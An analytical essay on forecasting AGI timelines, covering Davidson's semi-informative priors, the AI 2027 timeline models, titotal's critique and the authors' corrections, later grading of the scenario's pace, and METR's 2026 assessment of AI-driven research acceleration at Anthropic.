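Tom Davidson tried to estimate the chance of AGI systematically in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that his model treats each calendar year as one attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success every time. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic rule for such cases gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. With no failures yet, the first AI researchers would have had a one in two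 chance of building AGI in their first year under this rule.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, finds severe problems with using Laplace's rule here and replaces it with a family of rules. The forecaster chooses the first-year chance using common sense and the history of other technologies. In the simplest version, if that chance is 1 in N, the chance after n failures is 1 in (N + n). If AI research began in 1956 and had failed for 64 years by 2020, the choice of first-year chance makes a large difference to the estimate.

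| First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036, judged in 2020 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 2.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6.8 |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 44 |

Davidson's central estimate was about 8%, and other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%. Reaching 40% requires a likelihood ratio of 66 when starting from 1%, but only 3 when starting from 18%. Someone who compares AGI with technologies that a research field set out to build and eventually did will start near 18%, while someone who compares it with changes as rare as the Industrial Revolution will start near 1%. Two people who agree about all the evidence since 2020 can therefore still disagree about whether it is enough to reach 40%.

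The first-year chance in a semi-informative prior is artificial, but stating it lets other people see how much of the conclusion depends on it. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* was therefore too harsh in calling the method "useless" because AGI research had no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes can mix them. If she gives equal weight to 1% and 18%, she starts at 9.5% and needs a ratio of about 6. With equal weights, even a very low estimate can't pull the average below half of the higher one.

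The same problem arises in forecasting how fast AI will spread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while electricity took decades to change manufacturing. Alexander compares AI to the personal computer, which he thinks was invaluable for most jobs about 20 years before most of them used it. He halves this to 10 years for AI, because AI has so far spread faster than the computer did at the same stage. His choice is sensible, but a forecaster who started from electricity would need much stronger evidence to reach 10 years.

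Expert surveys offer another prior, though the answers depend heavily on the question. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The median for high-level machine intelligence had been 2060 a year earlier. Survey respondents also already know about recent developments, so a forecaster who starts from the 2023 answers can't count the growth in computing power up to 2023 as new evidence, though one who starts from a base rate can.

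Trends give a more precise answer, but only if the forecaster knows what level the trend has to reach. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord points out that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as AGI. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps faster towards the end. If AGI requires completing tasks that take a person ten years instead of one month, that length has to grow another 120-fold, or about seven doublings. At seven months per doubling, this adds about four years to the forecast, even if the trend holds.

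### Wide forecasts need evidence too

A forecaster might instead spread her probability over many decades. Ord recommends this because informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must think many of them are almost certainly wrong, and because many informed people have wide ranges themselves. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

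This is a reasonable position, but it assigns about a 10% chance to the next three years and another 10% to dates more than a century away, and both figures need a reason. It also assigns a low probability to every single year, which is a mistake if the evidence favours a few of them. Suppose one forecaster gives 2030 a 20% chance and another, whose forecast is spread more widely, gives it 3%. If the event happens in 2030, that result favours the narrower forecast by a factor of nearly seven, whereas if 2030 passes without it, the wider forecast is favoured by a factor of only about 1.2.

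Disagreement among experts doesn't fully justify a wide forecast, because some of them may be mistaken, and averaging their views includes their mistakes. Ord therefore also gives reasons for a wide forecast that are about AI itself. Spending on computing power can't keep growing at its recent rate. The latest leaps are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a system can check its answers and try again. AGI may also need further conceptual breakthroughs.

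Alexander gives a separate reason for each part of his forecast. He sees a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The early dates could prove right if AI speeds up its own development, and the later ones if computing power runs short around 2028 or AIs can't learn continuously on the job. He puts the remaining 25% beyond 2045, mainly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and also out of some deference to smart people who disagree with him. This is the weakest of his reasons, and he is candid about it, but it supports as much of his forecast as the case for such AI by 2027 does.

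Forecasters can partly check whether their ranges are too wide by predicting nearer milestones. About 80% of the outcomes should fall inside their 80% intervals, and if nearly all do, the intervals are too wide. But forecasters who are well calibrated on next year's test scores aren't guaranteed to be well calibrated on AGI.

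## The evidence offered for 2027

The AI 2027 team published a statistical case for its date alongside the scenario. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) each estimate when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March 2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates. The definition of a superhuman coder is demanding, because the company must be able to run 30 copies for each human research engineer on 5% of its computing power, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

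The forecast's two models both assume that no catastrophe, supply disruption or deliberate slowdown occurs, so each author also gave an all-things-considered forecast that allows for such events.

### Time horizon extension

METR measures AI's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes humans. The first model, "time horizon extension", starts from the horizon at 80% success and estimates when it will be long enough for a superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* responds to the criticism that this approach merely extends straight lines on graphs by arguing that a straight line is a great place for a forecast to start. The model also needs several other inputs, few of which METR had measured.

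| Input | Value in April 2025 | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Current horizon | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months (80% range 2.5 to 9) | A judgement based on measured trends of 2.5, 3.5 and 7 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years of work; Jurkovic: 1.5 months | Judgement |
| Chance that doublings get faster even without AI's help | Lifland: 45%; Jurkovic: 40% | Judgement |
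| How much faster, if they do | Each takes 10% less time than the last | Judgement, with no range |
| Extra time to make the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months (80% range 0.5 to 30) | A judgement based partly on price trends |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | Lifland: 8.5 times; Jurkovic: 5.5 times | Judgement |

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. Every doubling takes the same time under *exponential* growth, but under the *superexponential* growth in this model, each takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic also gave a 10% chance that the doublings would slow down.

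Lifland's threshold of ten years of work, or 20,000 hours, is a little over 16 doublings from 15 minutes. At a steady 4.5 months each, the doublings would take until spring 2031. If each took 10% less time than the last, they would finish in spring 2028.

The simulation then shortens these times, on the assumption that better AI speeds up AI research. It draws most inputs from their ranges, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027 and the 80% interval ran from October 2025 to 2039. The most likely year was 2026, a year before the story's date.

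### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had compared AIs with human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks and set a target score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

The forecasters fitted an S-shaped *logistic* curve to past scores, assuming it would level off near 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. The simulation used a range of dates from each forecaster instead of using that date directly. Jurkovic's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

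An AI that does well on RE-Bench still works on small, tidy problems with a score to guide it. The model therefore adds the time needed to cross seven gaps:

- completing much longer tasks
- handling very large codebases
- working without tests or other outside feedback
- managing several connected projects
- learning the particular work of an AI company
- becoming fast and cheap enough
- anything the forecasters had overlooked

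The forecasters estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Their central estimates add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. The median of the total would be higher, since the gaps have long upper tails. The simulation then shortens the total to allow for AI's growing help with research.

| Median and 80% interval | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
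|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | n/a |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All three moved to a later date or range once they allowed for what the models left out, and none had a final median of 2027.

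### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecast. He had read the code as well as the text and had asked Lifland to check his draft for factual errors. He concluded that the models had neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good fit to past data, and that people shouldn't base life decisions on them.

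His central objection was to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the time for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As n grows, this total approaches but never exceeds 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The median moved to 2035, because about half the simulations used other curves. But a model of AI progress shouldn't give 2026 as the most likely arrival date when the starting AI can do almost nothing.

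The superexponential curve also makes the forecast less sensitive to disagreements about the threshold. Lifland's required horizon is about 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight on the superexponential curve.

The 10% figure matters far more, and nobody had measured it. The table below uses Lifland's threshold and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

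| Time saved on each successive doubling | Months to reach the threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | Spring 2031 |
| 5% | 51 | Mid-2029 |
| 10% | 37 | Spring 2028 |
| 15% | 28 | Mid-2027 |

Titotal also ran the models backwards to see whether they could reproduce the past. The superexponential version fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. The code's multiplier for AI's help with research was about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools made research slower than it would have been without AI. The multiplier for 2025 was 1.1, so the code implied that AI's contribution had nearly doubled the pace of algorithmic research since 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was a gain of 3% to 30%.

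A better fit wouldn't have shown which curve was right either. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to them almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon before 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible-sounding story. The dates they gave for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

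He thought the second model was worse in some ways, because its extra parts added more guesses. The logistic curve depended on an assumed ceiling. When he estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI scores had almost stopped rising, which he didn't believe either. The simulation used the forecasters' own ranges, though a reader could easily think it used the fitted curve.

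Finally, he objected to a graph that the team had put in the scenario and shared on social media. It showed time horizons rising along an accelerating curve to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander called the curve AI 2027's prediction, and he and Kokotajlo pointed out that new AI models fit it. But neither timeline model had produced the curve. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the timeline models used 10%. When Lifland compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it wasn't representative.

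### What the authors accepted and rejected

Lifland answered within days, partly on Kokotajlo's behalf, and the group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In December, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) published a full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They accepted several of titotal's points and rejected most of the rest.

They attributed the poor fit with past data largely to a bug. The code had AI tripling the speed of algorithmic progress at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but Lifland had intended slightly less than a doubling. Fixing this made the time horizon model's median forecast nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve match past horizons much better, though they admit that this was luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing. The steady curve now fitted the three earliest measurements worse.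 They add that a model shouldn't have to match such a short and noisy record closely.

They also apologised for the graph. Lifland had intended to replace it with a typical run of the forecasting model but ran out of time before the launch. While preparing the reply, they found that the curve had a bug of its own, which made it climb too fast in 2025. They argue that this had understated their case, because new AI systems that matched the graph were ahead of the forecasting model's actual predictions. That is a fair point about the direction of the evidence, but, as they acknowledge, those results mostly supported fast doublings and provided little evidence on whether doublings were getting faster.

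Their other concessions were smaller. They withdrew an argument for acceleration based on companies releasing models sooner after training, and accepted that the second model combined its RE-Bench and time horizon parts badly. They also added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which was missing from the original opening of *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*.

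Lifland and Kokotajlo still defend the superexponential curve. They say their reasoning in April was underdeveloped, but that they should have given the curve a probability higher than 45%. They offer two arguments. The first is that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR defines horizons by how long tasks take people. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The second is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned to manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take a lot of new specialised knowledge.

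The first argument is persuasive about the end of the curve, but it doesn't show that the acceleration begins with 15-minute tasks, and the date depends on when it begins. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months. Titotal's other objection to the second argument was that, with the model's central figures, AIs go from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, even without AI helping with research. He couldn't see what would improve them so much in that time.

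The authors had a better answer to the nanosecond test. They think the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AIs are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That moves the whole curve later, as it should. This explains the test's absurd result, but the forecast is still just as sensitive to the 10%.

Lifland had already changed the models in May 2025 in response to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The most important change was to account better for diminishing returns in software research. Together with the fix for the bug titotal found, these changes moved the time horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

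Lifland and Kokotajlo call revisions of this size normal in such a young field. They may be right, but a reader in April 2025 would have needed to know that ordinary checking could move the median by more than two years. After the corrections, 2027 still had a 30% chance, though that figure relies on the authors' other judgements, including the disputed curve. Lifland had said in June that someone who rejected the built-in acceleration but accepted the rest of his updated model would still get a chance of more than 10%.

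### A rough model or none

Titotal offered no model of his own. He thought any forecast he made would also be very shaky, and advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The authors replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, pays a lot now for benefits spread over a career. If she ignores AI because the forecasts are speculative, she is in effect assuming that AGI is far away. If she avoids every long commitment because anything might happen, she is giving a lot of weight to the chance that AGI arrives soon.

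Lifland and Kokotajlo see intuition alone as the alternative to modelling, and they think intuition plus a model is better. A published model also lets other people find its mistakes, as titotal and Johnson did. A commenter on *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* mostly agreed, saying that some hedging against unknown dangers is wise but building a model is still better than not building one.

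This is a good argument for making an estimate, but it doesn't show that a complicated estimate is better than a simple one. The obvious alternative was METR's long-run trend, with a doubling every seven months and no acceleration. It reaches Jurkovic's threshold in about 2031 and Lifland's in about 2034. The authors included both acceleration and AI's help with research because they would otherwise have had to adjust for them by intuition. That makes their assumptions easier to inspect. It also means that their dates differ from the simple trend's mostly because of things they judged rather than measured.

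### What other reviewers thought

FutureSearch helped write the forecast, so its disagreement is especially informative. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz praises the benchmarks-and-gaps method and accepts the first half of the forecast, but explains why FutureSearch's median was 2033. The largest difference was over how long it would take for AIs to be able to work without feedback. FutureSearch expected 18 months, while Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates averaged about 4.5. AIs learn from people's ratings or automatic tests, and if a project takes a person six months, producing or checking examples of good work may take about as long. FutureSearch also expected more trouble with large codebases, a slower fall in costs, and difficulty getting many AI agents to divide up a job and combine their results.

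So forecasters who used the same method and broadly agreed about RE-Bench still made forecasts five years apart. They couldn't use data to settle the disagreement, because no AI had yet reached the stage at which the gaps would matter.

A reviewer in *Comments on AI 2027* doubted the method, arguing that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and so tend to discover new gaps after AIs have crossed the old ones. A respondent pointed out that earlier benchmarks had usually been much further from the real goal, but accepted the warning, since people once thought that an AI would need general intelligence to play chess well. The forecasters had allowed time for overlooked gaps, but had little basis for choosing among their central estimates, which were 3 months for Jurkovic, 5.5 for Lifland and nearly 15 for FutureSearch.

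Several readers sided with titotal on the curve. *The practical value of flawed models* says its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, because it looked suspicious, but hadn't noticed how strangely it behaved. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, praised the critique for its detail and for giving the forecasters a chance to respond. He also thought that a good way to make a model less wrong was to publish a wrong answer at length and then listen to the criticism.

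### Three different questions

Whether the models are sound, whether 2027 is a good forecast, and whether the authors had good reasons for believing in it are separate questions with different answers. People on both sides often argued as if a verdict on the models also settled one or both of the others.

The models weren't sound enough to support a particular year. Their general approach was reasonable, and FutureSearch was willing to use one of them, but the dates depended on a few judgements that the data barely constrained. The April versions also contained a serious bug. The scenario had many reviewers, but that is little reassurance about the models. A member of the team later estimated that the timelines work had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and said that almost none of the people who were sent the timelines work seemed to have looked at it.

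The year 2027 was still plausible without them. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold took ten doublings. At the 3.5 months per doubling that METR had measured since 2024, they would finish in early 2028, and at the 2.5 months it had found on another coding test, in spring 2027. These dates don't require acceleration, but they do require a low threshold and a recent trend that might not last. The authors also pointed out that many researchers at AI companies considered AGI by 2027 possible. Those researchers know the work well, but they had also chosen to join companies trying to build AGI. Even FutureSearch, whose forecast was the slowest of the three, had an interval that began in 2027, which implies about a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by some point that year.

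Kokotajlo said in an online discussion that the median behind the original date rested on arguments about training AIs to act on their own and on a "very crude, handwavy" early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. He said the team would have rewritten the scenario if it had concluded from the finished models that 2027 wasn't plausible. Checking the date against the models did help to move his median, but it wasn't a severe test, because forecasters who choose most of the inputs themselves are unlikely to get an answer they find absurd.

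Titotal's critique therefore weakened the reasons the authors had given readers more than it weakened the authors' own beliefs. Readers who had trusted the graphs as simple extensions of measured trends had good reason to trust them less. The critique mattered little to those who had mainly trusted Kokotajlo's judgement, but they were relying on his intuition and record, which outsiders find much harder to check than code.

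### How strong a claim the evidence supported

The timeline models forecast only when a superhuman coder will arrive. Even a perfect forecast of that date would not show whether the AIs would be misaligned or how governments would respond, so it could support only one part of the scenario.

For the date alone, the evidence available in April 2025 was enough to show that 2027 was coherent and had a non-negligible probability. FutureSearch's estimate of 10% and the corrected time horizon model's 30% differ widely, but both are well above 5%.

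The evidence was much weaker on whether the milestone was more likely to arrive around 2027 than at a later date, such as the mid-2030s. The faster doublings since 2024 were some evidence for an early date, but they rested on few measurements, and METR had suggested that they might reflect a one-time gain from a new kind of training. Forecasters who gave that possibility more weight could reasonably prefer the later date.

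The models gave some support to the team's claim that 2027 was the single most likely year. The benchmarks-and-gaps model originally peaked in 2027, and in the May update 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely. The time-horizon-extension model peaked in 2026 at first and in 2027 after the update. But a change to a model can move the median without moving the peak. Titotal found that removing AI's help with research from the original benchmarks-and-gaps model made Lifland's median four years later but left the peak in about the same place.

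With Lifland's inputs, only the uncorrected time horizon model gave a better than even chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, at about 55%. Lifland didn't believe that figure even in April, when his all-things-considered median was 2030.

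## What later events show about the choice

Readers can now judge *AI 2027* by later events as well as by its April 2025 models. By December 2026, more than half of its main timeline had passed, and it contains many claims written so that readers could check them.

### Scoring an unfinished story

A claim is easiest to check if it has a date, a number and a source that will publish the real figure. The forecast of OpenBrain's revenue meets this standard once the scorer accepts OpenAI as the closest real counterpart. The claim that AI agents will bungle ordinary jobs in mid-2025 has a date but no number, so scoring it takes judgement. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company's model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

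A prediction that misses its date can still show how fast the world is moving along the story's course. In February 2026, AI Futures Project turned each numerical prediction into a *pace of progress* multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For a level that the world has since reached, the simplest version is:

pace = time the story took to reach the level ÷ time the world took to reach it

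OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion by June, about two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much by October, about six months after publication, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

If a measure hasn't yet reached its predicted level, a scorer can compare its actual gain with the predicted gain. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points rather than 13, or about a fifth of the predicted progress.

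Both methods need a reliable starting point, which sometimes doesn't exist. The group scored AI's speed-up of software research as behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. The speed-up was therefore far below the forecast level, although its growth during the year may not have been far behind.

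### The grading of February 2026

Overall, AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was running at roughly 65% of the story's pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest single training run. The group thought that no company had trained a model with much more computing power than was used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it was very unsure because companies reveal so little about their training.

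The 65% figure depends on how the group combined the results. It averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66%. Combining individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the group considered this a worse indicator.

Suppose a scenario makes six predictions about computing power, all exactly on schedule (a pace of 1), one about valuations with a pace of 0.3, and one about research speed with a pace of 0.2. The average pace is 0.81 across the eight predictions but 0.5 across the three categories. The category average is usually fairer, because the six predictions about computing power largely measure the same thing. But it gives a category with one unreliable estimate as much weight as a category with six good ones.

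This choice affects the forecast. In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from the start to the end of 2027. The next table shows where those two dates fall when the time from April 2025 is stretched to fit each pace. The dates in the 65% row match the group's own.

| Way of combining the results | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest figure | 58% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
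| Overall estimate | 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | Summer 2027 | End of 2028 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |

The group expected the pace to slow as computing power and research staff grew more slowly, which moved its estimate for the 65% case to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 it added a note that, based on newer data, the pace was about 75%.

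Anyone scoring the forecast also has to decide which version of the prediction to use. METR's measure of AI's time horizon at 80% success rose 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matches the story's speed. It rose only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve that the team had published and shared. The first comparison is a fairer test of what the team believed, and the second is a fairer test of what it told readers.

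*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10%. A pace multiplier depends mostly on growth, so this uncertainty affects it less than it affects a forecast based on when the horizon reaches a fixed length.

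The group also graded the story's descriptions of 2025 and found most of them on pace. As predicted, personal-assistant agents struggled to find users and specialised coding agents took off. The story also described people using agents through Slack or Teams. This didn't happen much, but the group accepted the "spirit" of the prediction. That is reasonable, though the group was grading its own story, and outsiders might have been less generous.

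### How other forecasters did

A scenario's overestimate of the pace of AI progress matters less if other forecasters overestimated it too. The *AI 2025 forecasting survey*, which asked people to predict AI progress by the end of 2025, allows a rough comparison. Respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88%, and the actual score was 81%. AI 2027 made a similar error, although it expected a score of 85% about six months earlier. Respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, while AI 2027's forecast of OpenAI's revenue was only slightly too low.

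Some older forecasts were too slow. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Tom Davidson's earlier model of AI takeoff gave AGI in 2040 when he built it. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. So although the scenario looked somewhat too fast by early 2026, that did not mean much slower forecasts had been right.

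### Revisions in both directions

The team kept changing its forecasts as the dates in its scenario arrived. From December 2025 it mostly forecast two milestones. An *Automated Coder* (AC) exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

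| Date of revision | Kokotajlo's forecast | Lifland's forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in 2032 | A rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | New methods and data |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

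The December model put full coding automation about three to five years later than its predecessor had. Most of the change came from the modelling rather than new evidence about the world, especially from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. Kokotajlo felt that full coding automation couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly went with the model because he thought his intuition was probably wrong.

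In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed part of this in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moving their AC medians about a year and a half earlier. They did so because, based on new measurements, they now believed time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought AC would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that judgement alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

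In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to rely less on time horizons. They estimated *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumed that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months. These put AC 5 × log₂(19) months away, or about 21 months, in May 2028. But nobody knew the present uplift well. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in an April survey, which would bring AC forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo used the bottom of the range in a METR study, 1.04, as a rough lower bound, and this would delay AC until spring 2030.

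The three authors combined this method with others based on time horizons and revenue, which gave similar dates. They said their timelines were only slightly shorter than before, and estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Less than three months later, the team made a much larger change, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using internal test scores, data on training and interviews with researchers. The data covered three recent models that were better than any Anthropic had released.

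The blogger thezvi quotes METR's conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

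METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR doesn't think these can explain how long it has lasted, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them,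 saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

METR also gave reasons for doubt, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It warned that AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so the index may overstate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff had estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

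The report nonetheless contains information that no public grading could have included. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, people who scored AI 2027 on released models in the summer of 2026 were using evidence that was already out of date.

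### From a speed-up to a date

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its old rate. A rough calculation gives the same figure. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would bring the rate to about 1.7. Replacing 1.9 with METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3, and keeping the 80%, gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.6.

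A value of 1.7 would put the world about five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. In February the group had scored the world as behind the scenario in several areas, including AI's help with research. The same scenario can therefore be too fast on test scores and too slow on the speed-up that matters most to its plot.

A doubling of overall progress would also mean that AI had multiplied researchers' labour by much more than two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but had no part in the report and didn't see the unredacted version.) AI improves through more training compute and better software. If software used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If it used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5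 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so software progress rises only with the square root of labour. To allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution, she uses a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about 10. This is close to the staff's own estimate of 12, but the agreement may be partly luck, because squaring an uncertain number makes it much more uncertain.

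The AI Futures team had not expected this. Its most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's from August, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. thezvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

Such a surprising result should make a forecaster both doubt her model and check the measurement. Suppose she had given the speed-up a 4% chance, and thought METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After the report, she should raise her estimate to 25%. To go much higher, she needs either more trust in METR or other reasons to think that 4% was too low. The team had some such reasons, since it never fully trusted its model and also relied on other evidence.

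The team then used *trajectory filtering*. The team's model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for unknowns such as how quickly AIs learn to choose good experiments. The team kept only the futures in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched the estimate from METR's report. In those futures, the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later because the remaining futures had slower growth.

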